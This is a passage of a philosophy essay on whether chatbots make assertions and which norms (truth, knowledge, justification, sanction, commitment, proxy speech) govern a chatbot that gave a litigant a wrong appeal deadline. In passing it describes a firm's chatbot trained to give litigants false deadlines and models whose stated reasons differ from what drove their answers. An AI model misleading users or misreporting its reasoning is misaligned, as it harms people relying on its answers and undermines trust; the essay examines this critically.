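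Rosenkranz's example is Rudy Giuliani's assertion that there was widespread voter fraud. There was none, so Giuliani did not know that there was, and by the third principle he ought not to have asserted it. But he did know that he was asserting it, so by the second principle he was allowed to say "I assert that there was widespread voter fraud."

Rosenkranz adds that whatever one may do must be compatible with everything one ought to do. Giuliani ought not to make the claim, so it must then be permissible for him to report that he is making it while not making it. But his report would then be false, so he would be asserting something he did not know, which the first principle forbids. The argument also works if we replace "know" with any other condition that requires truth.

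Williamson can avoid the problem by judging permission separately for each statement. Rosenkranz replies with another case. Suppose Donald Trump knows that whenever anyone near him says Biden's name, he will claim that the election was stolen. Since he knows this, he may say it. But saying it requires saying Biden's name, so making this permitted statement would lead him to make a forbidden one.

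This is a serious problem for a rule that speakers have to follow. It matters less for a standard used to grade statements, because a grader can mark one sentence right and the next wrong without permitting either. A rule of criticism for chatbots could therefore require truth even if Rosenkranz is right about the rules for speakers.

His own proposal forbids speakers from asserting something when they are in a position to know that they do not know it, but it does not require the assertion to be true. This also explains why the lottery statement and Moore's sentence sound wrong, since any speaker can work out that they do not know either one. A chatbot would breach this norm if it could detect from its internal states that it was guessing at the deadline, but not if nothing available to it revealed the error.

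Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, think that all the usual norms are too strict. In one example, John is bringing takeaway to dinner, and Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that it will be Indian and smaller chances that it will be Chinese, Thai or Italian. If someone asks Liam what John will bring, "He'll bring Indian" sounds like an ordinary answer. In another example, a game show contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started. When the host makes her guess, she answers, "The war started in 1760." Her answer is also acceptable, although everyone knows she doesn't know the date.

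The contestant still can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." The knowledge norm can't explain why, because she could properly have said either half on its own, so the example weakens the argument from Moore's sentences. Mandelkern and Dorst's norm is to say what you believe, where a belief can be little more than a best guess that balances accuracy against informativeness.

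Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that these are guesses or predictions, which have weaker norms than assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that if guesses and assertions differ only in their norms, it is trivial that assertions have the stronger norm.

The chatbot said "30 days" in 55% of trials, which matches Liam's confidence about the takeaway. But Mandelkern and Dorst allow that standards vary with context, and say that a witness under oath would be unwise to say whatever she thinks. A legal deadline also calls for a higher standard than dinner does. And everyone can tell that Liam is guessing, while the litigant can't tell from one answer that the chatbot might have given another.

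Others deny that assertion has a special norm. Greenberg argues in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion* that a general rule against acting on epistemically faulty beliefs is enough. Someone who sincerely asserts something acts on a belief, so if the belief is badly founded, the assertion is wrong in the same way as any other action based on it. A chatbot would have to meet more conditions to breach this rule than to breach the truth norm, because it would need to have beliefs and act on them.

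Peter Pagin doubts the comparison with games. Chess players rarely disagree about the rules and can consult a rule book when they do, but philosophers cannot agree on the norm of assertion. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp reply that speakers agree about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, which Pagin co-wrote, answers that philosophers disagree about those too, including the blameless mistakes. Herman Cappelen goes further. He thinks we don't need the category of assertion to explain how people talk. Benton objects that such sceptics have not offered a better explanation of the evidence for the knowledge norm.

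Even if the sceptics are right, the chatbot's statement "30 days" can be false, and the chatbot can lack evidence for it. The sceptics deny only that a special rule of assertion explains what is wrong with the statement.

### What knowledge and justification could be for a model

How much the knowledge and justification norms require of a speaker's mind depends on what knowledge and justification are.

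*Defining Knowledge* (2024) adapts several definitions of knowledge to language models. Under one, a model knows something if it has a true belief with some justification, which rules out lucky guesses. Another follows Williamson's idea that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief and justification. Under this definition, a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank". In an extreme version, the bank is the model itself, so the model knows whatever it outputs. That version would make the knowledge norm useless for evaluation, because no output could breach it.

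Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. A small child who recognises her mother's voice on the phone knows who is calling, though she can't explain how she recognises it. To meet this standard, a model needs only a belief-like state produced by a reliable process.

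It isn't always clear which process to measure. Suppose a chatbot gets 97% of legal questions right, 90% of questions about deadlines, and 20% of questions about deadlines that changed in the past year. The litigant's question about a deadline that changed last month belongs to all three groups, so the process behind the answer is 97%, 90% or 20% reliable, depending on which group we use. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Choosing the narrowest group does not solve it, because the narrowest possible group contains only this one answer, and the process would then count as reliable whenever the answer is true. Evaluators can at least measure these rates for a model, which is much harder to do for a person's memory.

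On other accounts, reliability is not enough, and the believer must have access to reasons. Mikkel Gerken's norm for a central type of assertion requires speakers to be able to state their reasons for believing what they say. How good the reasons have to be depends on the context.

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models are justified only in the reliabilist sense. Hila uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, and reflective knowledge, which also requires the knower to be able to justify their methods. Models have something like animal knowledge because they reliably pass on information that people have already checked, but they lack reflective knowledge because they cannot evaluate evidence and have no access to the reasons the information is well founded.

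The claim that models cannot evaluate evidence looks out of date, since a current chatbot can open the court's rules, compare them with an older page and identify which to trust. Hila's point about access to reasons is harder to answer, because a model can generate a plausible reason for almost any answer. Freedman and Toni found that a model's stated reason for a choice was often not the one that had most influenced the choice.

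Accounts of this kind therefore need a subject that can both give and weigh reasons. Giving a reason could be as simple as producing the court's rule when the user asks "How do you know?" Weighing it requires the rule to affect the answer. If a tester replaced the rule with an anonymous forum post, the model ought to become less confident. If it didn't, the rule was probably not its reason.

The demand for reasons cannot be too strict, or most people would fail it too. Hila points out that students take most of what they know on trust from textbooks, and commuters cross bridges without checking the engineering. If "I read it in the textbook" is a good enough reason for a student, "I read it on the court's website" should be good enough for a chatbot that has read the site and responds to what it finds there. The chatbot would need to weigh evidence about deadlines, not moral reasons, so this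 requirement does not make moral agency a condition of justification.

### Four versions of the deadline answer

The chatbot's answer can meet one norm and violate another, as four versions of the case show. In each, the true deadline is 14 days. In the first, the chatbot reads the court's official page, which is out of date, and says "30 days". In the second, it has no useful information and says "14 days" because of a random draw between several guesses. In the third, it says "14 days" because its training covered this court well. It is right about such deadlines 99 times in 100, but it can't cite a source. In the fourth, the user pastes in the court's current rule, and the chatbot says "14 days" and cites the rule, but a probe of its internal states shows that it still represents 30 days as the true deadline.

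The table uses Lackey's version of the justification norm, which requires good support for the claim but not belief in it. "Process" means a reliable process is enough, and "reasons" means the speaker must be able to give and weigh reasons.

| Answer | Truth | Knowledge (process) | Knowledge (reasons) | Justification (process) | Justification (reasons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False but well supported: "30 days" | Breached | Breached | Breached | Met | Met |
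| True by luck: "14 days" | Met | Breached | Breached | Breached | Breached |
| True and reliably produced: "14 days" | Met | Met | Breached | Met | Breached |
| True but contrary to what the model represents as true: "14 days" | Met | Breached | Breached | Met | Met |

The lucky guess meets the truth norm, and the wrong answer from the official page violates it. That is reasonable if we care only about what happens to this litigant, who meets the deadline in one case and may miss it in the other. But a tester who wants to predict how the chatbot will do next time should prefer a system that reads official pages to one that guesses. Either kind of system can give one correct answer, so the tester needs repeated trials, which can often show which kind it is.

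The verdicts on the well-read chatbot without a source are the only ones that depend on whether reliability is enough. A reliabilist can say that it knows the deadline, much as a court clerk may know it without remembering where she learned it. Someone who requires reasons could accept the clerk's statement "I've worked here for 20 years" as evidence that her memory is reliable. The chatbot could offer its test results as similar evidence if it had them and they affected how confident it was. The chatbot in the table has no such evidence, so it fails the requirement for reasons.

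When the chatbot says "14 days" while still representing 30 as true, it fails the knowledge norm, on the usual assumption that knowledge requires belief. It also fails Kvanvig's norm and the simpler rule to assert only what one believes. It passes Lackey's norm because the court's rule supports the answer, and in that respect it resembles the visitor who calls the skywalk safe. If the user had insisted on 14 days without pasting in the rule, and the chatbot had said "14 days" just to agree, its answer would have been true but unjustified.

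Zheng and colleagues tested how models themselves treat cases like this. They described a speaker, Robin, in 12 situations and asked 12 models to rate how likely she was to say each of four sentences. For models in three of the four families, the ratings fitted the rule "assert only what you believe" better than "assert only what your evidence justifies". When Robin's evidence supported a claim but she believed the opposite, almost all the models rated her as likely to say what she believed.

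These ratings are weak evidence about the norms that govern models' own statements. The models were describing Robin, and they were asked what she was likely to say, which isn't quite the same as what she was permitted to say. Their answers were also inconsistent. When given a sentence like Moore's and asked what state of mind Robin might have been in, most models accepted at least one state in which, by their own earlier ratings, she would not have said it.

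## Whether asserting requires a speaker who can be sanctioned

The answer "30 days" is subject to the norms of assertion only if the chatbot asserted it. Philosophers who compare assertion with chess think, as Peter Pagin describes the view, that nobody can make an assertion unless the norm of assertion is in force for what they say, just as nobody can make a chess move unless the rules of chess are in force. Some philosophers think that a norm is in force for a speaker only if the speaker understands it or intends to be bound by it. Butlin and Viebahn think that others must be able to sanction the speaker for breaching it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

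1. Something can assert only if the norms of assertion are in force for it.
2. Those norms are in force for a speaker only if the agents it deals with can sanction it for breaching them.
3. Nobody can sanction current chatbots in this way.
4. So current chatbots do not assert anything.

The second premise comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. On one version of this idea, a rule is part of a practice, and not merely written down, when people sanction those who break it. The usual sanction for careless assertion is that others stop believing you.

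The third premise depends on what a sanction is. As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions:

- Hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, because users can track how often they are right. Some may meet the second, because developers use people's judgements of credibility to shape how a model answers. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that even advanced chatbots fail the third.

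Butlin and Viebahn support the third condition by imagining a thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, yet it seems implausible that it asserts anything or that anyone can sanction it. They conclude that a speaker must also have something to lose.

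The example doesn't isolate that condition well, because the thermometer lacks many other things too. Williams and Bayne point out that it cannot defend or explain its readings, and does not switch between anything like stating, joking and asking. They find it less obvious that a thermometer with such abilities would fall entirely short of assertion. We can also imagine giving the thermometer interests and nothing else. If every press of its button hurt it, we would have a reason to stop pressing, but the "21°C" on its display would be no more like a claim than before. This doesn't refute Butlin and Viebahn, who hold only that a speaker without interests cannot assert, but it suggests that our reaction to the thermometer has little to do with its lack of interests.

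Human examples don't settle whether asserting requires a speaker who can be sanctioned. A dying woman who tells a nurse where her will is has clearly asserted something, although she will be dead before anyone checks. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that a speaker only has to be the sort of being that can be sanctioned, and she is. Even someone who didn't care about being believed could be sanctioned, because he would be worse off if people stopped believing him and nobody came when he shouted for help. Every human speaker has interests, so no human example can show whether a speaker without them could assert.

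### What a speaker needs to have at stake

Having interests is much less demanding than being a moral agent. Butlin and Viebahn do not offer a theory of interests, but they suggest that a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about some features of itself or its surroundings. A six-year-old who gets upset when nobody believes her can be sanctioned by disbelief, whether or not she could deserve blame for lying. A future model could likewise be open to sanctions, and make assertions, without being a moral agent. So on the sanction argument, current chatbots are exempt from the norms of assertion because they cannot be sanctioned, not because they are not moral agents.

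When developers retrain a model because of its bad answers, they correct it, which meets only the second condition. To count as a sanction, retraining would also have to be bad for the model, as it might be if the model had goals of its own and the new weights no longer served them. Another difficulty is that the litigant can press a thumbs-down button but can't retrain the model. Only the developer can do that, and the change comes after the conversation is over. This difficulty is less serious, since a bank's customers also have to rely on a manager to discipline a careless cashier.

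Small children are a problem for the sanction account. Williams and Bayne consider a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did that day. Adults keep some track of how reliable children are, and a child can learn from being told "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". But toddlers are not sensitive to their reputations in the way adults are, and there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for them. A toddler therefore meets the three conditions no better than the thermometer does. Butlin and Viebahn could accept that toddlers do not yet assert, which is not absurd. But the toddler's answer seems far closer to an assertion than a temperature reading does, and the three conditions do not explain why.

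A bank feels nothing, but it can make a false statement about its interest rates and may lose customers as a result. If going out of business is bad for a bank, it is hard to see why being withdrawn from use is not bad for a chatbot. Perhaps the difference is that a bank's losses fall on its owners and staff, who care what happens to it and act on its behalf, while a chatbot's losses fall on the people behind the company that runs it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), German and Canadian courts in two recent cases in effect held companies strictly liable for what their chatbots said, although the German case is still on appeal.

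### Assertion as a commitment

The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains assertion as undertaking a commitment. This includes a duty to give reasons for the claim if someone challenges it and to withdraw it if the reasons fail. Conversation partly consists of keeping score, with each participant tracking what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it. Someone who asserts that the deadline is 30 days is also committed to the claim that an appeal filed on day 20 is in time. If the litigant then produces a court rule that contradicts this, the speaker has to explain the conflict or retract the claim.

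Williams and Bayne note that advanced chatbots defend and explain their statements, mostly avoid blatant contradiction, and retract statements when shown to be wrong. But behaving this way may not amount to undertaking a commitment. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen 2022) distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A system that captions pictures conforms if it produces "tiger" when shown a tiger. A participant can also offer the norm as a reason ("tigers have stripes, leopards have spots") and dispute whether it is the right norm. Schlangen considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would never need to give reasons or dispute norms, and replies that there is often no single correct standard to match. People can dispute, for example, whether a plant is a weed or whether "30 days" includes weekends.

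In 2022 Schlangen could say that language systems only conformed to norms. That is less clearly true of today's chatbots, which can argue at length about what counts as a weed. But Schlangen also says that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of a commitment, and that the organisation deploying it must therefore take the commitment on. This second point does not depend on how well the system argues.

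Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, similarly distinguishes sensitivity to norms from responsibility for meeting them. If a user corrects a model's output that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model produces an apology and changes its answer to Canberra. In a new conversation, it may answer Sydney again. Leighton concludes that the model adjusted its output without revising any commitment. Its sentences are "commitment-apt", meaning they can work as commitments in a discussion, but no speaker is responsible for them.

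A model's repeating a claim it retracted in an earlier conversation is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can't make assertions. A woman with severe amnesia may retract a claim in the morning and repeat it in the afternoon, but she asserted it both times. And if the speaker is a single conversation's instance of the model, then a new conversation has a new speaker, and we shouldn't expect it to honour another speaker's retraction.

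Leighton accepts that some systems write out their reasoning or retrieve earlier answers from memory, but denies that this makes them responsible speakers. A responsible speaker would also have to recognise its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as binding and take responsibility for resolving conflicts. Suppose a chatbot with a memory comes across the court's current rule and sends the litigant a message: "On Tuesday I told you 30 days. That was wrong, and you have until Friday." It has identified its earlier answer and resolved the conflict without being asked. Leighton could insist that the chatbot still does not own the answer, but then no behaviour would count as evidence of ownership, and we would need some other way to tell which speakers own their answers.

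Brandom's idea of keeping score offers an alternative to the sanction account, because it makes commitment a status that people give one another. The litigant can treat the chatbot as committed to "30 days" and demand a reason. If that were enough, a chatbot would undertake a commitment whenever a user treated it this way, and so would a parrot whose owner did the same. A defender of the commitment account therefore has to say when it is proper to treat something as committed. One natural answer is that it must be able to bear the consequences of breaking its commitments. That brings back the third condition on sanctions, so the commitment account may not be a real alternative.

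### Partial assertion, make-believe and a broader concept

Williams and Bayne classify chatbots as proto-asserters, which fall between asserters and non-asserters. A proto-asserter has only some of the features of a full asserter, or has them only to some degree. Toddlers are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of features. Williams and Bayne call a toddler's "zoo!" a "proto-assertion" because she is still learning to assert, much as a child who takes a few unsteady steps is neither a walker nor a non-walker.

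Williams and Bayne consider the usual objections to chatbot assertion and find that each identifies something chatbots lack only in part. They answer the objection that a text-based system cannot understand "red" by noting that a blind person partly understands the word. They answer the objection that chatbots have no intentions by citing Todd and colleagues, who found internal states in language models that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish. Altering these states can start or stop the task, so they do part of what an intention does. Chatbots may also meet two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions for being subject to sanctions.

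Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree, since promising and betting do not seem to come in degrees. Williams and Bayne can point to children, who seem unlikely to go from babbling to asserting all at once. A harder problem is that meeting two of three conditions is not always partial success. A cheque that needs three signatures is not partly valid with two. If the norms apply to a speaker because it has a stake in being believed, a system without that stake may not be even partly bound by them.

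Calling a chatbot's output proto-assertion also leaves open how strictly to judge it. Adults are lenient with a toddler who says "zoo!" after a trip to the park, because she is learning and nobody relies on her answer. A litigant who relies on a chatbot's answer needs it to be held to a stricter standard.

Mallory's view that chatbots' outputs have meaning only in make-believe rests on widely held theories of meaning. These theories require, for example, that a speaker intend to communicate or be able to choose whether to follow a convention. Mallory discusses ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that played a therapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum called this delusional thinking, but Mallory thinks she was imagining that she had a conversation partner, much as a theatre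 audience imagines that a prop dagger is real.

Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks we learn from chatbots in a similar way.

Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's view, a chatbot is the same kind of thing as a calculator, only a better prop. The litigant's case suggests a further objection. Children pretending that the floor is lava will run across it if the house catches fire, but the litigant still relies on the chatbot's answer when the appeal is at stake. Mallory can say that the litigant carries information out of the game, as a traveller does with the boot. But then it is reasonable to act on the answer because of a belief that the chatbot is reliable, and the pretence explains very little.

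Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, also deny that model outputs have meaning. Leighton replies that maps and written notes have no intentions, but we can still draw conclusions from them and check whether they are right. Someone who absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" may not intend to tell anyone anything, but a passer-by who reads the note can still take an umbrella.

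Cappelen and Dever suspect that the usual theories of assertion are too closely tied to human beings. They predict that philosophers who set aside the merely human features will find a notion of assertion or saying that fits machine-learning systems, much as "fly" applies to aeroplanes although they do not flap their wings. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have not developed such a theory or shown that it would be better than existing ones. Flapping was easy to drop from the concept of flight because people mostly cared about getting through the air. But people disagree about whether we value assertion mostly for the information or also for having a speaker who answers for it, and a theory that broadens the concept would have to settle that disagreement.

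### Cooperation and mutual respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, does take a side. The argument starts with the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that conversation works because speakers cooperate, each contributing what the shared purpose requires. In outline:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.
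2. Present-day language models cannot have discursive respect.
3. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when assertion goes well, which is by cooperating.
4. So present-day language models cannot assert.

Almotahari defends the second premise indirectly. If you help me in a joint activity and I give nothing back, I am taking advantage of you, so your respect obliges me to respect you in return. If you asked a lost stranger at a station whether he needed help and then, when he started to explain, said you were just curious and walked off, you would have treated him badly. But a user who closes the tab in the middle of a chatbot's answer owes it no apology. If the chatbot had discursive respect for the user, the user would owe it some in return, so it must not have any. Almotahari suggests that this is because disrespect cannot harm a chatbot, whereas it can make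 a person "feel small".

One objection is that a reliable chatbot can give people knowledge whether or not it respects them. Almotahari agrees, but says that it would then pass on knowledge roughly as macaques do with their signals, rather than by giving its word. Similarly, he holds that very young children make assertions in the everyday sense but not in his technical sense, which covers only cooperative speech. His conclusion is therefore narrower than it sounds, because chatbots could still make assertions in the everyday sense.

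Almotahari's inference that chatbots lack discursive respect because we owe them none in return is doubtful. He defines discursive respect as a disposition to take someone's goal into account. The duty to return it comes from fairness, and we cannot be unfair to something we cannot make worse off. The missing duty may therefore show only that chatbots have no claim on us. They might still take the user's goal into account, as a chatbot seems to do when it asks which court the litigant means before giving a deadline. Almotahari replies that any state with the same role as discursive respect would create the duty to return it, but that is the point in dispute. He also allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a small child who owes none in return, so the respect can exist without the duty.

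Even if the argument works, it does not make moral agency a condition of assertion. Almotahari thinks chatbots lack the ability to be hurt, and a being could be easily hurt without being responsible for anything it does.

### A conversation with norms on only one side

Fenoglio holds that only humans judge a chatbot's answers and bear the consequences, and that an output has no standing until a human takes it up. Fenoglio accepts that models can predict their own behaviour and report on their internal states to some extent, but holds that these abilities don't affect whether models undertake commitments. Because that depends on a speaker's position in a practice, no behavioural evidence could show that a model had undertaken one, a result Fenoglio says is intended.

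The need for a reader does not set chatbots apart from human speakers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. L. Austin thought that speech acts such as asserting and warning depend on the hearer's being aware of the utterance and understanding it. A letter that nobody opens achieves no more than a chatbot's unread answer. Humans may not be the only ones who enforce correctness, either. An AI agent that rejects another agent's deadline for lacking a source applies a standard it got from people, but a child who corrects her little brother also got her standards from other people.

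The main difficulty is that if people confer positions in a practice, they could confer one on a machine. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do this. A court could, for instance, keep a public register of legal chatbots, record their errors and suspend the worst. Such a chatbot would have a reputation and could lose it. But putting the chatbot on the register would not settle whether losing its reputation would be bad for it, which is the question Butlin and Viebahn's third condition raises.

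### If models do not assert

If chatbots do not assert, the answer "30 days" breaches no norm of assertion, but it may still breach another norm, because other uses of language have their own rules. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, someone who reads a notice aloud has to say what is printed but need not believe it. A chatbot that summarises the court's outdated page is a little like that reader, since its answer is false but faithful to the page. If a chatbot produces "30 days" without any page, its answer cannot be defended as faithful to a source.

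Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller propose a category of "quasi-testimony" for machine outputs that people have designed to resemble testimony, and they include even the date stamps on photographs. Their definition requires the output to conform to a norm that is the same as, or similar to, a norm of human testimony. Read strictly, this means an output that broke the norm would not be quasi-testimony, so the definition would give us no way to fault it. It would be better to say that the norm applies to all such outputs, whether they meet it or not.

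Borrowing a norm of assertion to judge a language model's output requires a reason, and the way people use the output can provide one. Suppose the wind turns a signpost so that it points walkers away from the village. Nobody has asserted that the village is that way, since the council put the sign up correctly and the wind asserts nothing. But the sign is wrong by the standard that makes it useful to walkers, and someone ought to turn it back.

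The truth norm carries over easily to chatbots in this way. So does the demand for good support, because a tester can check whether an answer came from a reliable process, or whether it changes when the court's rule changes, without deciding whether the answer is an assertion. The knowledge norm carries over if the model has something close enough to belief. These standards apply because people use the chatbot's answers to find out about the world, so they do not apply when the user has asked for a short story. We lose the idea that they apply automatically, just because of the kind of act the chatbot performs.

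We can also judge the debt collectors' misleading chatbot this way, even if it does not assert anything. The firm offers it to litigants as a source of deadlines, and they use it as one. A source of deadlines should give correct ones, so "30 days" is wrong, whatever the firm trained the chatbot to say.

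## Who answers for a model's false statement

Walkers misled by a signpost can complain to the council. The litigant who filed six days late also wants someone who can explain the chatbot's answer of "30 days", correct it and perhaps pay for the damage. If the chatbot can't answer for its false statement, somebody else may have to.

### Speaking through a machine

One proposal is that chatbots make proxy assertions, in which one party (the principal) asserts something through another, as a company does through its spokesperson. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) explains the idea with a shopping trip. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to talk to people and make choices, but anyone who wants to know why she bought whole wheat flour should ask Bart.

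Nickel divides the authorship of machine speech in the same way. The machine works out what to say, and a person or company is responsible for saying it. A route planner can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that no one has ever considered, and the company behind it can still be answerable for them. Nickel also describes a coffee chain that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The debt collectors' chatbot is similar, since a firm that trains a chatbot to give litigants false deadlines misleads them through it, much as it would by telling a junior clerk what to say.

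In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) explain how a principal, such as a state, can be committed to a statement that none of its officials has considered. If a state taxes income at 6%, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from a person who earns $50,000, even if no official has heard of her. A tax collector who writes to her turns that general commitment into a particular demand.

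Green and Michel then imagine machines doing such work. Traffic I is a system of roadside cameras that sends speeding drivers a letter demanding €50. The system conveys that they owe the money, but Green and Michel doubt that it asserts this, because it has no inner representations of how things are or ought to be. RobotCops are mobile police robots that stop drivers, ask what happened and choose between a warning and a fine of up to €20. Green and Michel think these robots would have beliefs and objectives, and so could make assertions on the police department's behalf, as long as they stayed within the department's commitments.

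This condition causes trouble when a statement is false. Suppose a RobotCop misreads its radar and wrongly accuses a driver of speeding. Nothing in the department's rules committed it to that accusation, so on a strict reading the robot was not speaking for the department, and the driver has nobody to complain to. Green and Michel can't intend this reading, because they say that a tax official who invents a debt has lied on the state's behalf. It seems better to require that a proxy stay within the job its principal gave it, even if it does that job badly.

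### Chatbots with no obvious principal

A RobotCop has one job, but a general-purpose chatbot writes sonnets, cover letters and legal advice, and it is hard to say on whose behalf it speaks when it gives a deadline. Nobody at the developer has read the sentence, and it doesn't follow from anything the developer has committed itself to, as a tax demand follows from the tax code. The user can't be the principal either, because asking a question doesn't make someone the author of the reply.

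The developer would also be a strange speaker. On the same morning, it would tell one litigant that the appeal deadline is 30 days and another that it is 14, and argue for rent control to one student and against it to another. A bank can contradict itself too, when two branches quote different interest rates, and it has still said both. But the bank has a position on its rates and can say which branch was right, while the developer probably has no position on the appeal deadline.

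This objection is much weaker when a company gives the chatbot a narrower job. A law firm that puts a chatbot on its website under the heading "Ask us about your appeal" invites litigants to treat the chatbot's answers as the firm's. The firm doesn't approve each sentence, but receptionists also speak for their employers without having everything they say approved.

### A responsibility gap for speech

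Löhr accepts the proxy model for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But he thinks the model fails for more sophisticated chatbots. He imagines a future Alexa that runs your home, keeps you company and continues to learn from you. If it wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, he thinks it would be inappropriate to resent Amazon, because the product it sold you needs time to learn and Amazon doesn't control what the product says.

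Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when we would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody is a suitable candidate. Matthias, who drew attention to such gaps in 2004, gave the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control this. Critics such as Tigard reply that such cases may just be accidents, for which nobody has to be responsible.

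Löhr argues that this reply doesn't work for speech. In his example, a speaker who says a bank opens on Sundays owes it to the listener, not to people in general, to be right and to have good grounds. On his view, we can hardly make sense of assertion without such obligations. Somebody should therefore owe it to the litigant to be right about "30 days", but the company never gave its word and the chatbot seems unable to owe anyone anything.

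Löhr sees two solutions. We could deny that chatbots speak, but he thinks we would then have no language to describe what they do. Or we could broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers.

Denying that chatbots speak may have fewer drawbacks than Löhr thinks. Drivers readily say that the navigation system told them to turn left and was wrong, without supposing that it owed them the truth. The drawbacks of broadening responsibility to include chatbots depend on what their responsibility would involve. If a chatbot only had to apologise and correct itself, many already do that, but the litigant would still have missed the deadline. If it had to pay compensation, the money would have to come from someone else, as it would under List's proposal for insured AI systems.

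Löhr's example also relies on a machine that learns from its owner after the sale. The litigant's chatbot got its information about the deadline from the developer's training, so the developer can't ask the litigant to give it more time to learn.

### Whether a machine's output needs someone to vouch for it

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that if machines can't be responsible for what they say, their outputs give us no reason to believe anything unless a person steps in. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

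1. To assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it to others.
2. Only moral agents can take such responsibility.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

The first premise comes from Brandom's account of assertion as a commitment. Brandom compares a person who says "That is red" with a parrot trained to squawk the same words at red things. The parrot may be right every time, but it works only as a measuring instrument, because it has no idea that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks. A designer, manufacturer or regulator can vouch for a machine and then has to answer for its errors. They think we rarely notice that we depend on these people because somebody has already vouched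 for almost every machine we use. They say there is a "testimony gap" when nobody has vouched for the machine, or when we hold someone responsible who could not check the output.

The second premise is doubtful. Sparrow and Flenady point out that we praise and criticise people for their claims, and punish professionals for serious errors. But a child of six can answer "How do you know?" and withdraw a claim she can't support, well before she can fully deserve moral blame. Being answerable for a claim may therefore require less than being a moral agent.

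We can test this conclusion on instruments. When a nurse reads 39°C on a thermometer, nobody has vouched for that reading. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that the manufacturer vouched for the thermometer. But suppose a walker finds a thermometer with no maker's name on it, and it reads 0°C in melting ice and 100°C in boiling water. She then has good reason to believe its reading when she dips it in the sea, although no manufacturer or regulator vouches for it.

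Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they say that an output nobody vouches for is "evidentially worthless". They could say that the walker accepts responsibility for relying on it, but anyone who infers fire from smoke is responsible for that conclusion too, and smoke is evidence of fire without anyone vouching for it. Brandom accepts that we can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. Nickel agrees that a machine can't vouch for itself, but thinks we may still gain knowledge from its output. Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion is milder than their "worthless" claim, since they allow that it may be enough if a person with a record of sound judgment has watched the machine work reliably over time.

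Having evidence is still different from having someone's word. If a court clerk tells the litigant "30 days" and a friend doubts it, the litigant can send the friend to the clerk, who has to defend the claim. A litigant who relied on a machine has to defend its reliability or find someone else who will.

Testing reliability for oneself is much harder with a chatbot than with a thermometer. By checking a thermometer at two temperatures, the walker can learn a good deal about its accuracy at every temperature in between, but a chatbot that correctly names 50 capital cities may be very unreliable on appeal deadlines. Few litigants could test it on hundreds of deadlines, so they need to hear from someone who has. Most users therefore need someone to vouch for the chatbot, though the vouching isn't what makes its output evidence.

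### What companies still control

Companies have some control over what their chatbots say. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) discuss cases in which users harmed themselves or others after talking to chatbots, and compare chatbots with novels and video games. Game developers set the rules, players choose what to do within them, and the developers can change the game after release. Chatbot companies have less control over content than game developers do, because each user's messages shape the replies. But they choose the chatbot's initial personality, put some topics off limits, monitor how people use it and update it. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though they can't control every output.

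This argument extends to false statements. Anyone at the company could have predicted that the chatbot would get some deadlines wrong, even though nobody could have predicted that it would say "30 days" to this litigant. The company could have made it check the court's website before answering, or tell users to check for themselves. Löhr can accept this, because he agrees that companies are liable for defective products, but he would add that the company never gave the litigant its word. That may be true, but the company can explain the error, correct it and pay for the damage, which is most of what the litigant could want from someone who had given their word.

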